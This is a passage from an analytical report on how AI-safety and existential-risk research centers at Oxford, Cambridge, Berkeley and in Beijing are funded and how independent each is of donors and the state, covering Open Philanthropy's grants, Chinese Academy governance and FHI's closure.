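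FHI depended heavily on one funder throughout its life. The terms of its funding changed more than that dependence did. Sandberg describes the Open Philanthropy money as generous and unrestricted, and FHI used it to start a biosafety team, a two-year program for young researchers and scholarships for doctoral students. The staff grew to about forty.

### CHAI and its main funder

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch CHAI, according to its *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*. It wrote that Russell would probably not announce a center of this kind without substantial new money, and that it knew of no other funder that might provide such a sum soon. Russell estimated that CHAI could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year.

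A second grant, of $11,955,246 over another five years, followed in January 2021, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The grant raised the yearly amount from $1.1 million to $2.4 million, only about a third of what Russell thought the center could use.

Open Philanthropy also gave $200,000 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. More of its money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that hires staff and buys services for university research groups. Open Philanthropy paid BERI $250,000 to hire engineers for CHAI, after professors and students said the center could make more progress with engineers. It later gave $705,000 for two more years of collaboration and $500,000 for interns' stipends, software and computing. Together with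 the two main grants, these grants total $19.2 million, excluding BERI's grants of July 2017 and February 2022.

The next largest source is the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its listed grants include $779,000 for CHAI itself in 2020, $898,000 for the CHAI researcher Andrew Critch in 2021, and about $1.3 million for BERI's work with CHAI between 2021 and 2023. CHAI (2020) reported the first gift as $799,000, an apparently unexplained difference, and added that $247,000 given to BERI that year was also for its collaboration with CHAI. Nearly all of this money came from Jaan Tallinn, the CSER co-founder, and the rest came from Jed McCaleb, another technology entrepreneur.

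A group of donor funds gave about $120,000 more, bringing the total to $22.5 million, of which Open Philanthropy supplied about 85%. *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the EA Forum's online encyclopedia, lists totals to June 2022 that put this share at 95%, but it appears to leave out everything that passed through BERI. Open Philanthropy's share therefore depends heavily on whether an intermediary's grants count as the center's funding.

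Russell's own research had more varied funders before CHAI opened. He had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million. If that application had succeeded, the US government would have become a funder on nearly the same scale as Open Philanthropy, which set the size of its 2016 grant without waiting for the result. Adding Russell's earlier money to CHAI's would lower Open Philanthropy's share to 78%, but most of that earlier money was already committed to his and his students' work.

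*Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) described CHAI as supported by "gifts from independent donors who share an interest in achieving its objective". The description is accurate, but it doesn't show that one of those donors had given more than four fifths of the money.

The five-year grant from 2021 ended in about January 2026, and no announcement of a successor has turned up. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no grant to CHAI in its 2025 or 2026 rounds, although the 2026 round includes $297,000 for a Berkeley project on AI in healthcare. Open Philanthropy has also supported Berkeley professors directly, with $775,000 for the laboratory of Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's original investigators, and $2.6 million for computing in Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory. Donors can therefore fund safety research at Berkeley without funding CHAI. The center may have a renewal, unspent money or a new donor,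 and its size over the next few years probably depends on that funding.

### CSER's longer list of donors

CSER has always had more donors than the other two centers but has published fewer funding figures. According to CSER, two of its early private sponsors, the financier Wage and the New York investment fund manager Elenowitz, paid for a year of workshops, outreach and grant-writing. Their gifts were partly meant to attract larger ones.

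The Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for CSER's first big research program. The foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* describes a project under Huw Price that ran from October 2015 to September 2018 and was supposed to build a preliminary model of how to study such risks, then improve it through use. The foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* records a further $1,606,435 for a project under Martin Rees from December 2019 to November 2022. This second project was to forecast how different global risks interact, design policies against them and train people to use the results.

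Meanwhile the center had won a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, which supports research at Cambridge. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes announced the grant in *Fundraising Success* as the point when CSER stopped being a start-up. They thanked ten donors by name, including the Blavatnik Family Foundation, the Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment and the investment firm Ahren Innovation Capital, but gave no amounts.

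Donors have published some of the amounts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists five grants from 2019 to 2021, totaling only $292,000, to CSER or to BERI for its work with CSER. In 2024 it recommended another $280,000 for AI: Futures and Responsibility, a program that Ó hÉigeartaigh has led jointly with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The largest of these gifts is $1 million from the Future of Life Institute, whose support pays for a director's post for five years, according to its *University of Cambridge* (2023). The historian Matthew Connelly took up the post in July 2023.

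Connelly stayed for less than five years. The University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation* calls him a former director and names the political scientist S. M. Amadae as his successor. It also announces what is probably CSER's most important gift so far. In about 2025, Carl Feinberg, who made his money in software, endowed a professorship of global risk with a "multi-million-dollar" sum that the university does not specify. The university's *Spotlight on cultivation* credits the gift to cooperation between CSER's past and present directors and the university's fundraisers in Britain and America.

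Unlike the other grants described so far, an endowment can fund a post after the donor loses interest, because the university invests the capital and pays the professor from the returns. Rees called the gift a step towards making CSER permanent. But it secures only one professorship, and the rest of the center still has to raise money. In *Support us*, CSER tells potential donors that none of its work would be possible without them.

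The largest funder's share of CSER's money can't be calculated because the figures for the Isaac Newton Trust and the Feinberg chair are missing, and either could be the largest. The list of ten donors suggests that the share is much lower than at FHI or CHAI. But three of the ten can be traced at least partly to Tallinn, one of CSER's founders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund started in 2019 with about $2 million from BERI, which had received the money from Tallinn. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and has given money to it.

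### What is known about Beijing

Even the basic facts about the Beijing centers' funding are uncertain. Institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, such as the Institute of Automation, generally receive a core grant from the central government and competitive research grants. They publish annual budgets, but these list income and spending by broad category, not by laboratory, so readers cannot tell from them what the Ethics Center costs. If it is mostly a network of scholars employed elsewhere, it may cost very little.

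Grant acknowledgements in scientific papers are more useful. In the 2023 article that introduced its software for brain-inspired AI, Zeng's group thanks two state programs for support: the National Key Research and Development Program, which the science ministry then ran, and the Academy's Strategic Priority Research Program. So the Chinese government paid for at least part of Zeng's technical work. This doesn't show who paid for the ethics and long-term research, which needs no laboratory and which people on ordinary institute salaries could have done.

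The publication list also includes a 2020 survey on facial recognition and public health from BAAI, which the science ministry and the city had helped set up. BAAI probably paid for some of the work on the survey, since it published it in its own series. Its total spending on Zeng's center at BAAI is unknown.

A city bureau supervises Beijing-AISI but may not fund it. The institute's partner companies could be contributing money, computing, or only their names. The key laboratory's three founding institutions presumably each pay their own researchers, so the laboratory's own budget may not cover all of its fifty-odd members. No funding figure has turned up for either body.

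CLAI's funding is the most obscure of all. Its income and funders are currently unknown, as is whether it has a budget. This does not mean that CLAI hides its donors, because if it is little more than a website, it hardly needs any. Without more information, nobody can use its funding to argue that it speaks for the state or that it is independent of it.

Funding concentration in Beijing is also hard to measure because it is unclear whether the Chinese state should count as one funder or several. If it counts as one, its share of the money for Zeng's research may well be higher than Open Philanthropy's was at CHAI. But the science ministry, the Academy and the city of Beijing have different budgets and priorities, and a researcher turned down by one can apply to another. They are therefore separate funders for a researcher who wants money for an unfashionable topic, but much closer to a single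 funder when the topic is politically sensitive.

### Do donors shape the research?

The best-known complaint about money in this field came from two of its own researchers, Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI, and Luke Kemp of CSER, who published *Democratising Risk* in December 2021. The paper argued that a "techno-utopian approach", descended from Bostrom's work, dominated the study of existential risk even though its moral assumptions were those of a small and unrepresentative group. Cremer and Kemp wanted the field to separate the study of extinction from any particular vision of the future, learn from ordinary risk assessment, and give the public more say in its recommendations.

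Many of the field's donors belong to the effective altruism movement. In a post on the movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, Cremer wrote that some senior scholars had tried to stop the paper, largely because they feared it would offend funders who shared the approach it criticized. She and Kemp had also worried that they and their institutions might lose grants. Among other reforms, she proposed breaking up the large funding bodies and making each organization less dependent on technology billionaires.

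This testimony describes fear of donors and doesn't show that any donor threatened or punished anyone. But if researchers drop an argument because they fear a funder's reaction, the literature loses that argument whether or not the fear was correct, and the funder may never know. The shares calculated above make such fear reasonable. A researcher who offended Open Philanthropy could have endangered most of CHAI's income, while offending one of CSER's ten donors would endanger part of that center's.

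Later events count somewhat against the idea of punishment. Kemp led *Climate Endgame*, a 2022 article about catastrophic climate change, while still connected with CSER. When the Future of Life Institute published its $1 million grant to the center in July 2023, the grant summary described the article as agenda-setting. A funder close to the existential-risk movement thus publicized the work of one of the movement's sharpest critics and helped pay for a director at the center that had kept him. One case can't show how donors treat younger or less productive critics.

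Donors can also influence a field without frightening anyone, by choosing people who already agree with them. Open Philanthropy said it supported Russell because he seemed more focused on the risks that most concerned it than any other mainstream academic of his seniority, and because it hoped a well-funded center at a major university would make AI safety a respectable subject. It also paid a publicity firm $17,000 to promote Russell's book *Human Compatible*. This support affects which ideas have students, a building and a publicist, even if Russell never changes a word of his work, and over ten years that can shape a field more than instructions would.

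Any funder has to choose whom to support. University committees and research councils, like private donors, select people whose work they find important, and Sandberg recalls that such bodies prefer topics with prestige, a track record and a clear home in one discipline. Existential risk had none of these in 2005. If FHI and CHAI had relied on ordinary academic funders, they might not have existed, and there would have been no agenda for donors to distort. This is a good argument for having private donors, but not for having so few of them, since a dozen foundations with different opinions could have taken the same chance on the subject.

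FHI turned to AI several years before Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, made its first large grant in 2017, which is rough evidence that the donor did not set the agenda. Bostrom began the book that became *Superintelligence* in 2009. FHI held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011, when the Martin School was still its main funder, and hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Open Philanthropy's money did make the AI work much bigger, and the governance team that started in 2017 became FHI's largest.

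The clearest cases of funding influencing FHI's research come from earlier, when the institute was poor. Sandberg admits that it sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills. He quotes a comment attributing the scattered research to a lack of unrestricted funds, which meant that "we have to chase academic funding pots". For the European enhancement project, staff produced the required "deliverables" while trying to protect time for the questions they cared about. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers' reliance on the same few catastrophe models could cause a crisis like that of 2007–08. In 2015, FHI produced a system for scoring that risk. Sandberg judged the work useful but not a natural fit, and FHI handed it to another Oxford institute.

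The funders that visibly redirected FHI were a public body and an insurance company, both of which paid for a specified product. The billionaire's foundation chose researchers whose aims were roughly the same as its own, then let them do what they wanted. The terms of a grant seem to affect day-to-day research more than whether the money is public or private. The number of alternative funders matters more for what a researcher dares to publish.

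### Tallinn's three roles

Tallinn, a CSER founder and donor, led the first large investment in the AI company Anthropic in 2021, and Moskovitz invested in the same round. CSER studies how governments should regulate companies like Anthropic, so Tallinn has a financial interest in a subject the center advises on. This is a conflict of interest whether or not it has affected CSER's work.

Bias toward the donor would be hard to recognize from a paper's conclusion. A law capping the size of new models would probably reduce the value of Anthropic's shares, but expensive safety rules could increase it if they kept out smaller competitors. A CSER paper in favor of strict regulation could therefore be honest advice against the donor's interest or a disguised favor to him.

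Tallinn's other gifts are better evidence that he wants more than to protect his shares. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed $1,017,000 from him for PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, and $775,000 for METR, which tests AI companies' models for dangerous abilities. In 2025 he gave $371,000 to AI Lab Watch, which rated the companies on safety. His grants to CSER, at least those made through the fund, were also small compared with its other support.

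If the fortunes behind these grants grow when AI companies do well, then funding for research on the dangers of AI rises and falls with the industry. This can matter even if researchers favor no company, as long as they know that their next grant depends partly on the success of the business they study. Feinberg's endowment and the Templeton grants have no obvious link to AI investments, which is a further reason to value CSER's longer list of funders.

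The fund's preferences also seem to have changed. Neither CSER nor CHAI appears by name in its 2025 or 2026 rounds, while independent organizations receive large sums. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which left Oxford in 2021, was listed for $552,000 in 2026, with a further $274,000 if it could raise matching funds. Bostrom's new organization, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, received $170,000 in 2024 and $60,000 in 2025. Perhaps CSER and CHAI did not apply. If they did, donors may now prefer groups that have no university to slow them down. According to Sandberg, after both the funder and the university had approved one small grant to FHI, getting the money into FHI's account took another 308 emails.

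### State grants as a source of influence

The same tests apply to Zeng's funding, though there is much less evidence. China's National Key Research and Development Program invites bids on topics described in its published guidelines. Its terms resemble those of the European enhancement project more than those of Open Philanthropy's gifts to FHI, because the funder sets a task and the researchers promise results. The Academy's salaries may give researchers more freedom, since they don't end with a project.

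Zeng may have shifted his research toward what the state would fund or, more simply, the government may have started paying for work he was already doing, much as Open Philanthropy did with Russell. His publications fit both explanations. Until about 2013 he wrote mostly on searching and organizing information on the web. He published papers on the structure of neurons and on brain-inspired vision in 2014 and 2015, and on AI ethics from 2019. Chinese research policy was moving in the same direction, and the national AI plan of 2017 made brain-inspired computing one of its priorities. But in 2010 Zeng was already publishing on web search modeled on human memory.

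Deciding between these would require seeing the applications that failed. A ministry or foundation that repeatedly rejected work on the long-term dangers of AI would be steering the field even if every project it approved was excellent. Neither normally publishes its rejections, so the record of grants shows what governments and donors wanted to support but almost nothing about what they prevented.

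State programs paid Zeng's group to build more brain-like AI, yet he has called for slower development and warned of extinction, so the grants did not determine his conclusions on that point. They may still have influenced how he proposes to make AI safe. He hopes AI can learn empathy, which makes the technical work his group was already paid to do part of the solution. Similarly, the safety research that donors fund at CHAI builds on methods from Russell's own field. Researchers everywhere tend to conclude that the answer lies in their own specialty, so funders in Beijing and San Francisco partly determine which solutions are proposed when they choose which specialists to support.

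## How independent each center is of the state

Paying for research is only one way for a government to influence it. A government may also be able to close a center, choose its director or forbid its staff to publish, even if the center's money comes from somewhere else. State independence therefore depends on five questions:

1. Who can create or close the center?
2. Who appoints its head?
3. Who controls its budget?
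4. Who sets its research questions?
5. Who can stop it from speaking?

The table lists who holds each power, even if they have never used it. Answers marked "inferred" are based on the general rules for that type of institution, because we found no document that settles the question for the center itself.

| Center | Create or close | Appoint the head | Control the budget | Set the questions | Stop it from speaking |
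|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | University of Oxford | University of Oxford | Faculty of Philosophy, with donors' money | Its researchers, within the terms of grants | The university in part, as employer |
| CSER | University of Cambridge | University of Cambridge | The university, with donors' money | Its researchers, within the terms of grants | The university in part, as employer (inferred) |
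| CHAI | University of California | University of California | The university, with donors' money | Its researchers, within the terms of grants | The university in part, within constitutional limits (inferred) |
| Zeng's center at BAAI | BAAI (inferred) | BAAI (inferred) | BAAI (inferred) | Its head (inferred) | BAAI (inferred) |
| Ethics Center | Institute of Automation (inferred) | The institute's director and Party committee (inferred) | Institute of Automation (inferred) | Its head, within the Academy's priorities (inferred) | The institute and the Academy (inferred) |
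| Key laboratory | City of Beijing, which grants the status | Institute of Automation, perhaps with the city's approval (inferred) | Its three founding institutions (inferred) | Its head, within the laboratory's stated aims (inferred) | Its founding institutions (inferred) |
| Beijing-AISI | City of Beijing, through the supervising bureau (inferred) | Not found | Not found | Its dean, within a mission that includes national strategy (inferred) | The supervising bureau (inferred) |
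| CLAI | Not found | Not found | Not found | Its director (inferred) | Whoever employs its director (inferred) |

State bodies hold nearly all of the five powers at the Institute of Automation, while no ministry holds any of them at Oxford or Cambridge. The Chinese authorities can also take down any website or article, which limits every Beijing center. CLAI might be the most independent of these centers, or it might only look that way because it has the least paperwork.

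### How the Academy governs its institutes

The Chinese Academy of Sciences answers directly to the State Council, China's cabinet, and the same few people hold scientific and political authority at the top of the Academy. Its president, Hou Jianguo, is also secretary of its Party Group, the committee through which the Communist Party leads the organization, according to *中国科学院召开2025年度工作会议* (2025), the Academy's report on its annual meeting. Hou also sits on the Party's Central Committee. The Academy's *Leadership* page lists Wu Zhaohui, a computer scientist, as both vice president of the Academy and deputy secretary of the Party Group.

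The institutes have more freedom than this suggests. According to a case study from DORA, an initiative to reform research assessment, each institute is a separate legal entity and runs its own internal affairs. The Academy's headquarters keeps overall responsibility and uses regular evaluations to hold the institutes to its strategic goals. Those goals come from the national leadership. In its 2014 reform plan, which a national leading group approved, the Academy described the targets Xi Jinping had set for it as both a scientific task and a "major political task".

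An institute's director shares power with a Party committee. Under the rules of the Chinese Academy of Sciences Beijing Branch (2009), the institute's Party members elect five to nine people to the committee for a five-year term, which ends when the management's term does. The members come from the institute's leaders and from its best scientists and administrators. They take part in major decisions and work with the director to select, train, assess and supervise managers. The committee discusses candidates for vacant middle-ranking management posts and makes a recommendation. It appoints people to Party posts itself, after asking for the director's opinion. A separate discipline committee checks that the institute carries out Party policy.

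Under the 2009 rules, the Party committee was the "political core" of the institute but had to support the director in running it. Xu, Ding and Liu (2025) report that in most state research institutes the director now works under the leadership of the Party committee. The Institute of Automation has probably made this change too. Zeng's newer employer, Renmin University, has a similar arrangement, because presidents of China's state universities have worked under Party committees since the aftermath of the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

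The 2009 rules do not require the committee to approve individual papers. It more likely influences research through promotions and the institute's plans. Because senior scientists sit on the committee, a decision to discourage a project could look like ordinary management. Supervision from above is easier to see. According to the institute's news site, CASIA, in January 2025 the institute appraised its leaders and told staff how it had corrected problems found in an inspection. Two months later Wang Huning, one of the seven members of the Party's top committee, came on a study visit.

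The rules closest to Zeng's work are about research ethics. In October 2022 the Party Group of the Chinese Academy of Sciences issued trial instructions that put all of the Academy's ethics work under its leadership. Institutes that work on AI must set up an ethics committee, register it with the Academy and submit a report every January. The Academy's ethics committee reports to the Party Group once a year. When researchers publish or publicize results on ethically sensitive questions, they must follow the relevant rules and be "rigorous and cautious". The sensitive areas include work that could cause conflicts of rules or values over public safety, cultural traditions or social order, a category broad enough to cover a study of police surveillance.

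The same instructions encourage scientists to investigate ethical problems on their own initiative, give early warnings and discuss these problems with the public. They also call on scientists to convey "China's voice" on ethics abroad. A researcher can easily do both when the subject is human extinction, which no government wants, but the two conflict when a warning would embarrass China.

### The city bureau and the national committees

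Beijing-AISI is outside the Academy but answers to the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology, a government body responsible for developing the city's industries, including AI. Beijing Normal University calls Beijing-AISI a "new type of research and development institution", a Chinese category for bodies that can mix public and private support and have more freedom over pay and hiring than older institutes.

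What the bureau can do depends on Beijing-AISI's legal form. Xu, Ding and Liu explain that research institutes outside state ownership usually have a director who answers to a council. If Beijing-AISI is one of these, its council probably appoints the dean. Chinese non-profits of this kind normally need a supervising body to approve their registration, review their annual reports and agree to their dissolution. The bureau could then close the institute even if it had not written the institute's research plan. If Beijing-AISI is instead a public institution, the bureau probably has closer control and could also choose the dean.

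In either case, an office that promotes the AI industry supervises an institute that studies the industry's dangers. Consistent with this, Beijing-AISI promises to contribute to national strategies and amplify China's voice, as well as research long-term risk. Yet in the *People's Daily*, Zeng, as dean, called for slower development despite the bureau's interest in growth.

Zeng also advises the national government. According to BrainCog, he has served on the science ministry's committee on the governance of "next-generation" AI since 2019, and on the AI committee of the national body for science and technology ethics since 2020. Since 2021 he has chaired the Academy's ethics committee for information technology and AI. He therefore helps to run the system of ethics supervision that the Party Group leads, and has also been subject to it as an employee.

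These roles are advisory, so Zeng can give his views but has no vote on laws. Officials choose the members and can presumably replace them. Committee membership alone is a poor test of independence, since Zeng's list also includes an advisory council at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and, from 2018 to 2021, the advisory board of a Cambridge project on the risks of AGI. A better test is how much a member would lose by disagreeing. Zeng's Chinese seats all depend on the state that employs him, whereas Oxford could drop him from its council without affecting his salary.

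Zeng's employer could also affect outside bodies such as CLAI. The Chinese Academy of Sciences limits how many outside posts the senior and middle-ranking leaders of its institutes may hold, and for how long, according to CSET's translation of the *Administrative Measures to Motivate Leading Personnel of the Chinese Academy of Sciences*. Zeng ran a laboratory at the Academy's Institute of Automation, but it is unclear whether that made him one of these leaders. If it did, the Academy could have made him give up his post at CLAI without formal authority over CLAI.

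Zeng is not the Chinese state's only adviser on AI safety. China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutions. *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*, published by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, lists the Institute of Automation among its eight members, but not Beijing-AISI. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, in the online magazine AI Frontiers, suggests that this arrangement lets the government give several rival institutions a say without choosing among them. When that article appeared, the network had no staff or budget of its own. An official of the national planning commission had confirmed that it had government backing, but its exact relationship with the government was unclear.

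### The institute's own work on general AI

The Institute of Automation also works toward the technology whose dangers Zeng studies. *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), a CSET paper, describes a program in Wuhan that aims to find a path to general AI by putting AI into factories, commerce and public administration and letting it learn from the data. The institute is one of the organizations behind the program, and CSET expects the technology to help the state supervise social life.

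The institute's other projects also suggest ties to the state. In January 2025, the science ministry approved a national laboratory that combines researchers from the institute with others from the Academy. According to the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology's *State Key Laboratory of Brain Cognition and Brain-inspired Intelligence Technology* (2026), the laboratory will study how the brain forms concepts and makes decisions, then build AI on the same principles. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *2025 年中国科学院年度人物和年度团队拟表彰名单* lists the institute's team for a large AI model for science among the proposed award winners for 2025.

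These projects are politically important. Johnson (2025) argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* that AGI is now a top priority in the Party's increasingly centralized technology planning. If the projects succeed, he expects the resulting systems, including the values developers align them with, to be tied to the Party's rule. On this account, the government has a stake in whose values an AI should follow, a question that safety researchers also study.

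Zeng's position at the institute was therefore somewhat like that of a safety researcher inside an AI company, who knows the technology well and can talk to the people who build it, but depends on an employer that wants it to succeed. The comparison is imperfect because the institute has many laboratories and doesn't depend on selling one product. Berkeley also has researchers who build more capable AI, some of them in CHAI, but the university has no national target for AGI to meet. Zeng had another conflict of interest that would exist under any government, because his own laboratory was trying to build more brain-like machines.

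### Public universities and federal pressure

British universities receive public money but are legally separate from the government. Cambridge, not a minister, decides who directs CSER and whether it stays open. Since August 2025, universities in England have had a stronger legal duty to protect their academics' lawful speech. A government could still hinder CSER by cutting research budgets or refusing visas, but these measures would affect universities in general, and it could not easily single out one center.

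CHAI is part of a public university, so the distinction is less clear there. The California constitution requires the University of California to be "entirely independent of all political or sectarian influence". The governor appoints most of its governing board, the Regents, but to twelve-year terms, which are longer than any governor can now serve. As a public body, the university also has to respect the First Amendment, which limits its power to punish staff for what they say as citizens.

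The federal government tested these protections in 2025, when the Trump administration cancelled many research grants across the university. In the summer it suspended $584 million in grants at the Los Angeles campus and demanded more than $1 billion to settle accusations, including that the campus had tolerated antisemitism. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ordered agencies to restore many of the grants. In November she barred the administration from threatening funding cuts to force changes on the university. Berkeley was also under investigation, and in September it told about 160 students and staff that it had given their names to the US Department of Education.

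No report has turned up that CHAI lost a grant or changed its research because of this pressure. Relying on a few private donors makes CHAI vulnerable in other ways, but they supplied most of its known funding, so the federal government had little money to withhold from it. Its members are more exposed than the center, because they apply for federal grants for their own laboratories, and foreign students and researchers need visas.

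The episode weakens any simple contrast between free American universities and controlled Chinese ones. The government had no power to appoint CHAI's director, but it could still threaten the university that employs him. The university could sue, however, and often it was professors who sued, without waiting for their employer to act. The staff of the Institute of Automation have no comparable way to make a court restrain the Party.

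### How Oxford closed FHI

A center that is free of the government can still lose a dispute with its host university, as FHI did. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from raising money or hiring staff. FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university the following year to escape the restrictions, according to Sandberg. The faculty occasionally relaxed the freeze after negotiations, but many other researchers left when their contracts ended, and FHI could not replace them. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024.

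Sandberg describes these last years as a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". In his view, FHI needed to move quickly and try unusual people, while the faculty had rigid rules and made decisions slowly. It was nearly impossible to hire a senior researcher whose home discipline was not philosophy. FHI also preferred short contracts because the university made it hard to dismiss anyone, and it kept only about 30% of its recruits after their first term. This turnover gave Bostrom freedom to experiment, but it also meant that a hiring freeze would empty the institute within a few years.

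For *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, published in November 2024, the journalist Tom Ough interviewed people on FHI's side of the dispute and also collected criticism of the institute. Former staff say that the restrictions were meant to throttle their work, and recall that relations worsened after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. FHI then asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which the university did not welcome. FHI researchers who had forecast the first wave of COVID-19 were offered money to extend their forecasts to the whole world, but the university's rules made the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers.

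FHI also cooperated poorly with its university. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked there before he went to CSER, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff used the wrong email service and traveled without risk assessments. They once bought a guest a SIM card and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty with the bill. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led FHI's program for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's ideas but criticized him for neglecting the relationship with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom told Ough that this set FHI back by about a year. Sandberg concedes that the institute put too little effort into university politics and made serious mistakes in communicating with other departments.

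In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologized for a 1996 email in which he used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. The university suspended him while it investigated, barring him from contacting his colleagues or working for FHI. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. He returned to work a few months before the faculty decided to let the contracts expire.

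Oxford has said little about why it closed FHI. In a public statement, it said that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and decided to close the institute "after such consideration". It recognized FHI's contribution and said it expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. Bostrom says the university told him privately that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI, and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. Oxford has not contradicted him. The faculty chair declined to comment to Ough.

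Most of the detailed evidence therefore comes from FHI's own people, who had reason to blame the faculty. Their account is still believable because it includes much that is unflattering to them. The two explanations are compatible. FHI had grown larger than the philosophy faculty that housed it and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers, so the faculty had to administer a body that did little for its teaching or academic reputation. The Global Priorities Institute, which was also concerned with the long-term future, was still open in the same faculty when Ough wrote. He calls it less zany than FHI and easier for academics to understand. Its survival suggests the faculty objected more to how FHI worked than to its subject.

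Neither Sandberg nor Ough attributes any part of FHI's closure to the British government. Politicians had been listening to FHI. Several of its staff spoke to Parliament, and in 2021 the prime minister quoted a book by FHI researcher Toby Ord at the United Nations. Money could not save FHI either, because it needed permission to spend its largest grant and could not spend all of it.

The faculty had a smaller degree of control over speech. FHI lost the ability to update its website in 2022, and Bostrom could not speak for the institute while he was suspended. But nobody at Oxford seems to have forbidden a line of research or blocked a paper. After FHI closed, its researchers spoke freely about the university.

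### The statements Zeng signed

In 2023 Zeng signed the two best-known public warnings about advanced AI. The first was an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March. It called for laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and for governments to step in if they did not do so quickly. The second was a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published on 30 May. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Stuart Russell of CHAI also signed both.

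China's government did not support a pause. On 28 April the Politburo, the Party's leadership of about two dozen people, called for attention to developing general AI and preventing its risks. The internet regulator had just published draft rules for generative AI, mainly about data and the content chatbots may show the public. On the day the extinction statement came out, Xi Jinping chaired a meeting of the National Security Commission that called for better governance of AI security. In July, at the Security Council debate where Zeng spoke, China's ambassador warned against letting AI become a runaway horse.

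The government's language became more like Zeng's that autumn. Wu Zhaohui, then a vice minister of science and now the Academy's vice president, led the Chinese delegation to the British AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, according to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* By signing the summit's declaration, China acknowledged that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm.

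Zeng said more than his government did, and sooner, but the risk to him was probably modest. In March 2023 no Chinese company had a model as capable as GPT-4, so the pause would have stopped American laboratories and given Chinese ones time to catch up. The extinction statement named no country and asked for no particular policy. Signing both documents showed that he could express a fear his government had not, which is easier than opposing one of its decisions.

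Zeng's call at the Security Council for human control over the use of nuclear weapons is a similar case. He made it sixteen months before Xi and President Biden jointly affirmed the principle in November 2024, but there is no sign that China had ever opposed it.

### Criticism of governments

A harder test is whether researchers criticize their own state's actions. For China, surveillance is the obvious subject, since the police use facial recognition widely and Zeng works on AI ethics. In 2019 he and three colleagues published *Responsible Facial Recognition and Beyond*, which sets out the technology's risks and compares regulation in several countries. It warns that identifying people by their voice or walk raises similar problems. The paper criticizes a technology that the Chinese state relies on, but it is about responsible use in general. No case was found in which Zeng or a close colleague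 publicly criticized police surveillance or opposed a named national policy.

Some criticism of surveillance was possible in China at the time. Caixin Global's *Pilot Programs Are Spying on Kids in the Classroom* (2019) reported that a school in Hangzhou had used cameras to sort pupils' faces into seven emotions and show each pupil's resulting score on a classroom screen, and that the program had attracted criticism inside and outside China. In the South China Morning Post's *Artificial intelligence is watching China’s students*, an education official promised to restrict such systems and asked schools to use them with "extreme prudence". So criticism of cameras in schools would not prove that a researcher could criticize the police, since a local school or a technology company is a much safer target than the national security services.

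Zeng may have been silent on policing because he was ordered to be, or because he feared the consequences of speaking. He may also have raised the subject in private committees, or considered it less important than existential risk from AI. Most AI safety researchers in Britain and America don't write about police cameras either. Choosing among these explanations would require evidence such as a withdrawn article, an instruction or a colleague's testimony, and none is available for Zeng's centers. The Academy's 2022 instructions show that caution was official policy, but not that anyone applied them to him.

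CSER and CHAI have clearer examples of disagreement with their governments. Russell has campaigned for years for a treaty against weapons that choose and attack human targets on their own. The US government opposes a binding ban. In 2017 he appeared in *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of small killer drones. Campaigners showed it at a United Nations meeting on these weapons in Geneva. The US government's military research agency had helped fund Russell's work, but he kept his professorship and his center after attacking the government's policy.

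Martin Rees, a founder of CSER, sits in the House of Lords. He served on its committee on risk planning, whose 2021 report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, criticized the British government's assessment of national risks as needlessly secretive. That year, Haydn Belfield of CSER wrote *Future Proof* with FHI researchers and others, proposing changes to how Britain prepares for extreme risks. Sandberg recalls that a minister then mentioned the report favorably in a speech.

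The British examples are milder than Russell's. Officials can welcome advice to prepare better for disasters, and Zeng could probably give similar advice in Beijing. Russell's campaign is the best evidence of a difference in independence, because he publicly opposed a settled national policy on defense and there is no record of Zeng doing anything comparable. But Russell has tenure and an international reputation, so his example doesn't show how safe a foreign student at Berkeley would feel doing the same, particularly since 2025.

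### Can a state-hosted center be independent?

The case against the Beijing centers needs no evidence of censorship. It starts from the powers in the table:

1. The state can close the center, replace its head or end its funding.
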